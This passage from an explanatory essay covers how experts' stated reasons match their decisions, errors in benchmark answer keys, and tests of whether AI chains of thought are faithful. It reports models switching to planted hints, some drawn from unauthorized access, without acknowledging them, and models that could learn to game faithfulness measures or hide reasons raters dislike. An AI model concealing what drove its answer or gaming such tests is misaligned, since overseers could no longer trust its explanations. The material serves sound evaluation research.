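The doctors overrated family history. Cholesterol had about six times the average weight of family history in regressions of their decisions, but their median ratings were 9 for cholesterol and 7 for family history. Perhaps doctors' ratings on a ten-point scale aren't proportional to regression weights, and Harries notes that people are generally bad at putting numbers on moderate correlations. But no change of scale can explain why diabetes and family history got the same median rating when one had more than twice the average weight of the other.

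A linear equation can also miss a cue that matters only in combination with others. For example, a high dividend had almost no effect on Broker A's average rating, so an equation with one weight per cue would make it look as if he ignored dividends. Yet he liked a high dividend when profit margins were falling and disliked it when they were rising, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Of the five cues that had no significant effect by themselves, four had a significant effect in combination, and only the number of shares seems not to have mattered.

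This counts in the broker's favor, although some of these combinations may be flukes. Eleven facts make 55 pairs, and testing 55 pairs at the usual 5% level will produce two or three significant results by chance. Two combinations involving sales volume and price trends are more credible because they appeared in almost the same form for both brokers. Slovic also showed Broker A graphs of three of the broker's own combinations, and the broker gave a sensible explanation for each. That is weaker evidence, because the choice-blindness experiments found that people can give sensible explanations for choices they never made.

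Rules with thresholds cause a similar problem. The Swedish guidelines that Backlund and colleagues describe recommend the drug for most patients with diabetes or existing heart disease, and for other patients only if their estimated risk of heart disease within ten years is above 20%. Under such a rule, another risk factor wouldn't change the recommendation for a patient with diabetes, but it could for someone whose estimated risk is 19%. A regression gives that risk factor one average weight for both patients. As Backlund and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly show what rules or medical knowledge a doctor used.

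Harries tested on the Plymouth data whether rules of this kind were the main reason for the mismatch, and rejected the idea. Harries also reviewed studies that let experts describe their policies as rules, through interviews or by thinking aloud. If such rules were the main reason, the experts' descriptions should have matched their judgments more closely in these studies. But the experts still cited cues with no detectable influence, and their rules predicted their judgments worse than a plain linear equation did.

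#### Unnatural patients

The inferred weights depend on which cases the researchers choose. All the patients in Plymouth had cholesterol between 6.5 and 8.0. If the range had started at 4, cholesterol would probably have had a larger weight and the other factors smaller ones, even if the doctors thought in the same way.

Real cues also overlap. For example, overweight patients are more likely to have diabetes and high blood pressure. Evans and colleagues removed nearly all of this overlap to separate the cues' effects, so their doctors were judging a rather unusual population. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) had students judge possible roommates using either independent cues or cues that overlapped as they do in real life. Harries reports the average match between stated and inferred weights on Fisher's z, a stretched version of the correlation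 scale. The average match was higher with realistic cues than with independent ones, at 0.66 versus 0.43 for six cues and 0.92 versus 0.69 for twelve.

So people may know how much they rely on each cue in realistic cases better than the Plymouth study suggests. But when cues overlap, it is less certain how much weight their decisions show they gave each one. If one doctor says she relied on blood pressure and another says she relied on body weight, both explanations could fit the same set of decisions fairly well.

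Reading about patients is also different from meeting them. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) had 34 experienced nurses and 63 student nurses judge which of 25 patients were at risk of suddenly getting worse. They first read the cases on paper and then saw them again on a computerized mannequin with a bedside monitor. The weights they gave to some clinical signs changed. For example, the experienced nurses gave breathing rate more weight with the mannequin than they had on paper. But most changes across the whole group were small. The median weight for level of consciousness went from 0.245 to 0.236, and for temperature from 0.149 to 0.158.

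This is mildly reassuring about paper cases, although the comparison used a mannequin rather than a real patient. Everyone saw the paper version first, so practice could explain some of the change. The study didn't include the nurses' own accounts of how they weighted the information.

#### What a good fit proves

Equations of this kind often predict well. They can even outperform the person they imitate. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined studies that fitted an equation to a person's judgments and then compared the equation's accuracy with that of the person. Let rₐ be the correlation between the person's judgments and the right answers. The equation's own correlation with the right answers is G × Rₑ, where Rₑ is how well the cues can predict the right answers at best and G is how closely the equation's predictions agree with that best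 prediction. The gain from replacing the person with the equation is then:

Δ = G × Rₑ − rₐ

For nine physicians judging the chance of serious coronary artery disease, the equations' gain over the physicians was 0.07. For 40 family doctors deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, it was −0.05, so the doctors did slightly better than their equations. Overall, the equations did better than the judges, and there was no clear evidence that this depended on whether the judges were experts or novices. A likely reason is that an equation applies the same weights every time, whereas people are less consistent.

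A close fit therefore suggests that the equation has captured much of what is useful in the expert's judgment, but it doesn't show that the expert did the calculation. Researchers in this field call such models "paramorphic", a term that Harries traces to Hoffman in 1960, because they reproduce the pattern of someone's judgments without describing the thinking behind them.

An equation that predicts an expert's decisions from the facts of each case is often enough to check the reasons she gives. If adding a family history to a patient's file hardly ever changes what a doctor prescribes, then her statement that it was an important reason is misleading, whatever her thought process. The equation can support that conclusion if the cases are realistic and the researchers have checked whether family history matters in combination with other facts. It can't show the steps she went through, so it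 can't provide a corrected account of her reasoning to use as the standard instead.

### Recognizing a policy and passing it on

Perhaps experts know how much weight they give each factor but are bad at stating it. If so, they should be able to recognize the policy inferred from their own decisions when it is shown among others. Harries reports that students in two studies by Reilly and Doherty could do this far more often than chance. Harries also reports that Wigton found the same in a clinical setting, but only a personal communication supports this.

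This would matter a lot for benchmarks, since developers could show experts several descriptions and ask them to pick the one that matches how they decide, instead of asking them to write one. But Harries points out that if people's policies are similar in some ways and different in others, someone can pick their own from a lineup with only a rough idea of what they do, such as remembering that they never looked at age.

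Results for family doctors were less encouraging. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to identify their own policies among those of their colleagues. They were no better at recognizing the policy they had stated than the one inferred from their decisions. In a thesis, Harries rejected the idea that doctors have insight into their decisions but can't put it into words.

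Another way to test a description is to see whether someone else can use it to make the same decisions. Harries cites a 1983 study by Ekegren in which people described their policies to each other well enough for the listener to reproduce their judgments. Mathews and colleagues ran an experiment on people who had picked up a rule without being taught it. Others who followed these people's descriptions did better than chance, but never as well as the people themselves.

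Benchmark designers could borrow this test by giving a cardiologist's rationales for 50 patients to a colleague, who would then predict the cardiologist's decisions about 50 others. A rationale that lists everything in the file might look complete but would help little, while one such as "I treat almost anyone whose cholesterol is above 7.5" might help a lot. The test would favor reasons that affect decisions, and nobody would have to agree on which regression is right.

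Some expertise may be hard to break down into a list. Slovic repeats a story about a radiologist, famous for his diagnoses, who was asked why he thought a shadow on an X-ray was a cancer that had spread. He answered, "Because it looks like it!" To model his judgment with a regression, someone would first have to name the shadow's features. Anyone building a benchmark would also need a longer answer from him. He could probably have given one from a textbook, but it might not have described how he recognized the cancer.

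## How far experts agree on reasons, and how often the answer key is wrong

Suppose a second radiologist agreed from the same X-ray that the shadow was a cancer that had spread, but gave a different reason. If a benchmark's answer key contained only one radiologist's reasons, a model's score would depend partly on which radiologist had written the key. If that radiologist had made a mistake, a model would lose points for avoiding the mistake.

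### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often measure agreement between experts with kappa, because the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 steps of AI reasoning and mark each one sound or unsound:

| | Second doctor: sound | Second doctor: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: sound | 85 | 5 |
| First doctor: unsound | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 steps. But each of them called 90 steps sound, so if they had handed out their labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

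κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If each doctor had called half the steps sound and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa drops when nearly everything gets the same label, so kappas from different studies are only roughly comparable. In *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), three experts voted on whether to approve 30 templates for electrical engineering problems. They were unanimous on 27, but kappa was only 0.365 because just 5 of their 90 votes were rejections.

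### Agreement on answers and on steps

The main study by Gull and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison, because the same people judged both answers and reasoning. Five language models each attempted 60 engineering problems. Fifteen experts, three for each branch of engineering, marked the final answers, every step, and whether each solution reached the "milestones", the intermediate quantities in the reference solution. Kappa was 0.966 for final answers, 0.880 for milestones and 0.781 for steps.

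Each engineer later labeled seven of the responses again, blind, and the two passes agreed with a kappa of 0.828, only a little higher than the agreement on steps between different engineers. Much of the disagreement about steps may therefore come from engineers labeling inconsistently rather than holding different views. The comparison is rough because it uses 105 relabeled responses and a slightly different version of kappa. Still, we can't expect a model to agree fully with an engineer whose own labels vary.

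Physicians agreed somewhat less. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, used language models to insert errors into medical reasoning and asked physicians which steps were wrong. On 5,763 steps that two physicians labeled independently, they agreed 84.7% of the time (kappa 0.69), leaving about 880 steps that one accepted and the other didn't.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had three physicians check one model's responses against a list of criteria, then compared each physician's marks with a reference built from the other two. The average kappa across all criteria was 0.810. Agreement was lowest on whether the response had correctly applied a medical rule to the patient, which is arguably the part of the task that most clearly counts as clinical reasoning. The individual physicians' kappas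 there ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. They agreed much better on whether the model had done its calculations correctly.

All these experts were marking reasoning they had been given. Someone writing a reference rationale also has to decide which reasons to mention, so two writers would probably overlap less than two markers. The task format can also raise agreement. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) turned explanations of chemical effects from published papers into multiple-choice questions, each with four candidate explanations. Eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the papers, and on 94.0% of them at least five of the eight chose the published explanation. That agreement is impressive, but the chemists only had to recognize the best of four explanations, and a language model had already screened the questions for ambiguity, among other things.

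### Error, unclear questions and different routes

Kappa doesn't tell us why experts disagree, and the cause matters for what to do about it.

Sometimes an expert makes a mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* describes an exam question about the apparent angles between stars, which asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The question's author had derived the right expression but then made an arithmetic error. The correct value is 2 − √2, which the author would be unlikely to dispute.

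Sometimes the question or the instructions are unclear. In one problem from the benchmark introduced in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), the task is to find the energy of a quantum system, but the problem doesn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so two physicists could disagree without either being wrong. Adding one line to the question would resolve the disagreement.

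Unclear categories can have the same effect. In the physics audit, reviewers looked at answers that the grading software had marked wrong and had to decide whether the fault lay with the question, the software or the model. Two reviewers looked at each of 196 cases and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those, they agreed that the model was not at fault and disagreed only about whether the question or the software was.

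Sometimes there is more than one good way to solve a problem. Gull and colleagues show a correct solution that scored 1/3 for coverage because it took a valid route around two of the three milestones. Two engineers who prefer different routes will write different steps, even if both are careful and their instructions are clear.

More careful experts would reduce the first kind of disagreement, and better instructions would reduce the second. The third kind is worth keeping, but a benchmark with a single reference solution counts it as error. High agreement doesn't prove that the answer key is right, since experts can share a mistaken belief, such as the one about nitroglycerin.

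### Mistakes in expert-written keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gathered very hard questions from specialists in many fields. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research, then audited the biology and chemistry questions and concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question when the exam was put together, and the organizers hadn't required them to check the answers fully. The organizers' own later check found about 18%, which is still high for an exam meant to separate the best models.

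In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately checked each of the 2,500 questions, its answer and its author's rationale. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Among the questions that didn't pass, rationales were invalid more often than answers, so an answer key can be good enough for marking answers but poor for marking reasons. In chemistry, 67.3% of these questions had a valid answer and 70.3% had an invalid rationale, so at least 37% had both. In biology and medicine, 38.2% had an invalid answer and 66.4% had an invalid rationale.

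These percentages describe only the flagged questions, so the rate for the whole exam is lower. Some faults are fairly superficial. In the chemistry questions that the team revised, the most common fault in the rationales was a notation or formatting error that obscured the meaning. Still, the exam's standard scoring ignores the rationales, so errors in them could remain without affecting anyone's score. Anyone who later used the rationales to grade a model's reasoning would inherit those errors.

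Some corrections are debatable too. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects it. One question was how often the second model would accept the drafts if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware computes slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. An engineer who has watched such a system run might prefer the original answer, and could reasonably say that the question was unclear about whether the answer should hold in theory or in practice.

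The physics audit took answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that four benchmarks had marked wrong, and physicists decided where the fault lay:

| Benchmark | Marked wrong | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
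| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 supposed mistakes were the model's. Most of the grading errors occurred because software rejected a correct answer written in another form, such as P/(3√6) instead of √6P/18.

The audit's reviewers looked only at answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong, so they would have missed any case where the model and the key made the same mistake. They also read the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review before deciding, which may have biased them toward the model's answer.

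A fifth benchmark in the audit avoids the first problem. It contains 50 questions written by specialists in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Reviewers checked every question, whatever the model had answered, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found faults in 30 of the 50.

### When models make fewer mistakes than the key

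*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but the team at first thought several of those answers were wrong. When they examined these cases with the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, all of these answers proved right.

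The team graded only final answers, so it would have missed any bad step by an expert that didn't change the result. An answer key built from those experts' steps might well contain more mistakes than the one built from their answers, as happened with the chemistry rationales.

Once a model makes fewer mistakes than the key, the key is more likely to be the one that is wrong when they disagree. Suppose the key is right on 950 of 1,000 steps and the model on 980, and their mistakes are unrelated. We would expect the model to be right and the key wrong on 49 steps, the reverse on 19, and both to be wrong on 1. So the model is right in about 71% of the cases where they differ, but it is marked wrong each time. A perfect reasoner would score 95% against this key, while a model that copied all the expert's answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

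An answer key with some errors can still be used to rank weaker models. In the same physics study, the two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, solved 27 and 21 of the 50 problems, and a handful of errors in the key would hardly have hidden how far behind they were. Such a key can also show experts where to look for mistakes, which is how Chandra and colleagues found the errors in the solutions. Physicists who had overlooked a mistake in their own work could recognize it once they had another answer to compare.

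An answer key can also measure how closely a model follows a familiar route. In the engineering benchmark, the strongest models were nearly tied on final answers but differed in how many milestones they stated. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 stated more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when a program checked for matching numbers. The difference was no longer clear after Gull and colleagues excluded milestones that a judge model considered unnecessary for each model's route. They conclude that milestone coverage ranks models by how much of the reference route they show, not by how soundly they reason. An engineering teacher who wants students to see the familiar route could choose a model on that basis.

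### Several references and blind review

The simplest way to allow for different valid routes is to collect several reference solutions and score a model against the closest one. This would help the engineer who went around two milestones, if one of the solutions took the same route. It would not correct for a mistake that all the solutions share.

Blind review is better at finding mistakes. Before approving a template, each engineering expert solved one problem from it by hand and only then saw the reference solution. Gull and colleagues also mixed four deliberately faulty templates into each branch without identifying them. Every expert rejected all four, for 60 correct rejections out of 60. Solving the problem first matters because people easily justify whatever they have been shown, as annotators did when Wu swapped the responses they had chosen.

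The planted faults were all wrong numbers, such as a bad constant or a flipped sign, so this perfect record doesn't show that the experts would notice a missing assumption. But they did notice problems that language models had missed. Three models had screened the 150 templates and passed 147, and a majority of the experts then rejected 15 of those 147.

Zheng and colleagues gave language models more power, keeping a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it and dropping the question otherwise. This removed 1,600 of 14,982 candidates. It probably filtered out some careless corrections, but it would also have removed the cases a test of AI reasoning needs most, where the physician was right and the models shared a mistake.

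Experts can also settle disagreements through blind adjudication, where someone chooses between conflicting labels without knowing who gave them. The engineering experts did this for 255 steps. It works well when one label is a mistake, but when both are defensible, the adjudicator still picks one, and the answer key looks more certain than the experts were. Marking such items as uncertain, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 questions, seems more honest, although it leaves fewer questions to score.

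### Judging each step, and checking it by machine

Graders could instead judge each of the model's steps on its merits and give credit for valid alternatives, as they do for *PhysElite*. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* explains that this is expensive because experts have to verify every step, recognize valid alternative paths and spot subtle loopholes. Language models are cheaper graders but can be unreliable, especially on material beyond their own ability. CritPt's designers chose to grade final answers.

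To test how much judge models miss, Gull and colleagues introduced an error into a rule, criterion or formula in each of 60 error-free solutions but left every number unchanged. Four judge models labeled at most about a third of the altered steps as errors. An engineer who learned the wrong rule from such a solution might get wrong numbers on the next problem.

A computer can check some kinds of steps without an answer key. The same team wrote a program that recalculates all the arithmetic it can read in a solution. If a model writes that 0.92979 to the power 2/3 is 0.95300, the program flags it, because the result is 0.95263. The program flagged at least one calculation in 23.2% of one model's correct answers. An expert reviewed 189 flags and confirmed that 171 were real errors. Because the program doesn't use a human solution, it works just as well on a model that is better at engineering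 than the people who wrote the benchmark.

It checks only arithmetic, however, and flagged none of the 60 misstated rules. Even combined with a judge model, it caught only 36% of the flawed steps that experts found in correct answers.

Mathematicians can go further with a proof checker such as Lean. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but then nobody needs an expert's rationale to know whether the argument is valid. Most of a medical or legal argument can't be checked this way. A program can recompute a dose, but it can't check whether a patient's pain suggested a heart problem, or whether a restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society.

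These remedies all improve tests of soundness, but none of them tests faithfulness, because they examine the argument and not how the model reached its answer. The engineering checks, for example, cover only the solution a model returns, not the separate reasoning text that some models produce beforehand. A model could reach its answer in that text and then write a tidy derivation for the reader.

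Mechanical checks sometimes hint that a model did not use the steps it printed. The engineering experts found 178 incorrect steps in solutions with correct final answers, and 175 of them were calculation errors. If a model prints a wrong intermediate value and still gets the right answer, it may not have used that value. But the error may also have been too small to matter, or the later steps may not have needed the value. To find out, researchers would have to change the value and see whether the answer changes.

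## Tests that change the question or the written reasoning

A developer who suspects that a model diagnosed angina because the name of a cardiology clinic appeared at the top of the note can delete the name and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes to heartburn, the name made the difference, and an explanation that mentions only exertion and rest left it out.

She is comparing the model's explanation with its own behavior, so she doesn't need a cardiologist's rationale. The method also works when the model's answer is wrong, and researchers can apply it more cleanly to models than to people. Nisbett and Bellows couldn't have the same woman read the applicant's file with and without the spilled coffee, because she would have remembered the first version. Researchers can show a model both versions in separate conversations, because nothing carries over from one to the other.

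These experiments test only faithfulness, not soundness.

### Erasing highlighted words

DeYoung and colleagues put a test of this kind into ERASER, next to the scores for agreement with human highlights. It applies to explanations that consist of highlighted words. Let m(x) be the probability a model gives its answer after reading the whole text x, and let r be the words highlighted as its reasons. Researchers then run the model on the text without those words, written x \ r, and on those words alone:

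- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

If the answer depended on the highlighted words, deleting them should lower its probability a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If those words are enough to produce the answer, keeping only them should barely lower its probability, so sufficiency should be near zero. Neither score has a fixed pass mark, so researchers compare one set of highlights with another or with randomly chosen words.

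Suppose a model gives angina a probability of 0.95 and highlights the words about exertion and rest. The probability is 0.93 when those words are removed and 0.90 when only those words are kept. The sufficiency score of 0.05 (0.95 − 0.90) looks excellent, but the comprehensiveness score of 0.02 (0.95 − 0.93) shows that the prediction hardly depended on those words. If deleting the clinic's name lowers the probability to 0.40, the name has a comprehensiveness score of 0.55 and should have been highlighted.

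The main weakness is that a note with text removed is unusual input. The model may react to the gaps, or use a different method from the one it used on the full text. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which language models still predicted a sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed one.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can also test written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but their chains of thought never mentioned it. Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, it was acknowledged in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's.

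In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to one particular wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. The model passed if its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

Overall, the models passed 69.7% of the time, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. That overall rate is much better than the 2025 figures, but it depends heavily on the judging method. The 69.7% comes from a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. When Young instead used keyword rules, with three other judge models voting on cases the rules didn't catch, the models passed 82.6% of the time.

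| Hint | Pass rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Pass rate, keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion moves from second-worst to best. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds satisfies the keyword rules, but Sonnet may well classify the argument as independent of the professor. Both verdicts are defensible, because the chain of thought mentions the opinion that swayed the model without stating that it had an influence.

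DeepSeek-R1 passed 74.8% of the time here, nearly twice its 2025 rate of 39%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed since then. The pass rate therefore reflects the hints and the judge as well as the model.

It also matters which text people read. In a rougher keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the admission, though final answers are also shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who compares only the final answer with an expert's rationale will usually find no mention of the hint.

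Planted hints test only the influences researchers think to plant, which is their main weakness. A model that always discloses following a professor's suggestion might never disclose that a patient's postcode affected its answer. Disclosure can also depend on the kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

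### Editing the question

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary edits. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, ran the model again, and checked whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the added word.

In one example, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the task is to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B initially put the probability that it follows near zero. Adding the word "greyish" before "building" raised the probability to 93.8%. The model's explanation for its new answer was that sweeping the ground implied the man was outdoors. A human annotator might easily have written the same explanation, and a reader would not guess from it that the color of the building mattered.

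An earlier version of this test looked only at edits that changed the answer and measured how often the explanation mentioned them. A model can get a perfect score on that by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count the edits that made no difference. Suppose researchers make 100 edits:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
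|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stays the same | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The earlier score would be 15/20, or 75%. The newer one is the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) = 800 / 1,908 ≈ 0.42

Phi is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer, and about 0 if the words they mention are no more likely than others to have changed it, so repeating the question doesn't raise the score.

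But phi falls when influential edits are rare. If the model still mentions 75% of the influential words and 25% of the irrelevant ones, but only 20 edits in 1,000 change its answer, phi is about 0.16, although the explanations are as informative as before. This rarity occurs in practice. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the edits changed Qwen's answer. Phi also favors short explanations, because most of the words a longer one could mention had no effect. So Siegel and colleagues proposed another score. They ask the model for shorter and longer explanations, plot the share of influential words it mentions against the share of irrelevant ones, and measure the area under the curve. A single point at 75% and 25% gives an area of 0.75, however rare the influential edits are.

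Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models were more faithful, and models that did better on the tasks were more faithful by every measure. This is encouraging, but the tasks were everyday common-sense questions. Siegel and colleagues say that when an accurate model answers such questions, its true reason probably doesn't conflict with one that people would like. The result may not extend to cases where the true reason is embarrassing.

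*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to photographs by removing an object, such as a backpack. On two datasets, explanations written after the answer were better at tracking the influential objects (average correlations of 0.30 and 0.26) than reasoning written before it (0.20 and 0.13). So an explanation can describe what influenced an answer more accurately than the earlier reasoning does, even though it was written too late to affect that answer.

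The photographs also show how little a pass-or-fail score can reveal. In one version of the score, a model fails only if removing an object changes its answer and it doesn't mention the object. All eight models scored between 0.86 and 0.96. In a sample of 500 pictures, removing an object changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer 9.4% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.91 even if it had never mentioned an object.

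### Editing the reasoning

The tests so far check whether an explanation describes what drove the answer. Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on a written chain of thought by changing the text and keeping the question the same. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. They found that the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

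Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, made a benchmark of 7,186 problems for this purpose, covering mathematics, code, law and other areas. The procedure is:

1. The model solves the problem normally.
2. Researchers start it again on the same problem, but place a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer at the beginning of its reasoning, as if the model had written it.
3. The model continues reasoning from there and answers.

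The test counts only cases where the planted argument disagrees with the model's original position. To pass, a model must meet two conditions. First, its stance must be consistent, meaning that the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or the model's output explicitly identifies what was wrong when its position changes. Second, the planted text must have causal influence, meaning that it changes the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer.

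Twelve open-weight models failed 49.7% of the time. The pass rate ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and from 24% on code to 70% on legal questions. Most failures were inconsistencies after the planted argument. For example, a model might read an argument for B and then conclude A without mentioning any error. Accuracy barely correlated with faithfulness once Han and colleagues controlled for differences between models and tasks (r = 0.09).

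The models' training method seemed to matter more. In two model families, versions trained on worked examples passed about 60% of the time, and further training that rewarded correct answers lowered this to 46% and 51%. That kind of reward doesn't depend on whether a model's reasoning is consistent with its answer.

Han and colleagues' benchmark measures a mix of faithfulness and gullibility, so its results don't show that half of all AI reasoning is fake. Under their definition of causal influence, a model that spots the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer has shown none, so it fails. A model whose original answer was right can hardly pass without being misled. A model that ignores the planted text and solves the problem again from scratch also fails, even if its answer follows entirely from its own new reasoning. This may partly explain why pass rates are lowest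 in mathematics and code, where a model can easily check the work.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a model's confidence in the correct answer instead of checking only its final answer. They corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much of the correct answer's lead over its closest rival was lost. A fall from 8 to 2, for example, gives a score of 75%. On school mathematics problems, two of their three small models scored above 96%. But on logic puzzles, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5% while getting 99% of the answers right, which means it became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning was corrupted.

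The effect of corrupting a step peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and corrupting later steps had little effect. Since Ye and colleagues also deleted the rest of the text, some of the lost confidence probably came from the missing steps rather than the corrupted one.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Developers can train models on the results of such tests. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, explain that a fixed answer key wouldn't work for this, because a word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's, or the same model's after more training. A human-written list of good reasons would have the same problem even if every reason on it were correct.

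They rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an inserted word if it had changed the answer and leaving it out if it hadn't. On test questions with randomly inserted words, phi rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3. The improvement carried over to new datasets but hardly to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama reached only 0.18 on hints such as a teacher's opinion, and Qwen didn't show even this small improvement.

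In a separate experiment, the models were trained to say yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. The correlation between Llama's replies and whether the word had actually changed its answer rose from about zero to 0.54. But when these models explained their answers, they still left out the influential words.

Cheah and colleagues labeled words as influential only once, before training, so the models may have scored better partly because their decisions drifted toward those old labels.

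Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters. They gave a second model a question containing a hint, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and had it predict what the first model would have answered without the hint. Reasoning counted as faithful if the prediction was right. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to say that the hint had influenced it, and was then trained on the successful rewrites. Hase and Potts didn't try to stop models from following hints, so a model could still defer to professors as long as its reasoning made that clear.

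This raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of hints by about 35 points. The score accounts for false alarms, so a model couldn't raise it by always saying the hint had an influence. When the question was changed to a related one, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, predictions improved by only 2 points. The training also didn't carry over to hints that argue against an answer instead of for one. So the training can clearly make models disclose influences like those they trained on, but there is less reason to expect them to disclose an influence nobody anticipated.

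Training on a measure also rewards models for gaming it. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could learn to list every adjective and adverb in the question, since those are the words researchers insert. It could also learn to explain itself faithfully except when its real reasons would displease the people rating it, which would be much harder to notice. Cheah and colleagues found no significant increase in copying from the question, though the explanations got shorter.

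### What else an edit can change

All these tests assume that the answer changes because of the factor the researchers had in mind, but sometimes it changes because the edited text is odd. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one step at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, and also gave a model a single step by itself. They conclude that OpenAI's o4-mini reasons more genuinely than any other model they tested. On film reviews, removing a step changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time, and a single step reproduced the answer only 1.6% of the time.

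But each film review in this test is either positive or negative, so random guessing would reproduce the model's original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6% suggests that o4-mini often gave no usable answer to the edited text, and that this was scored as proof that it needed the missing steps.

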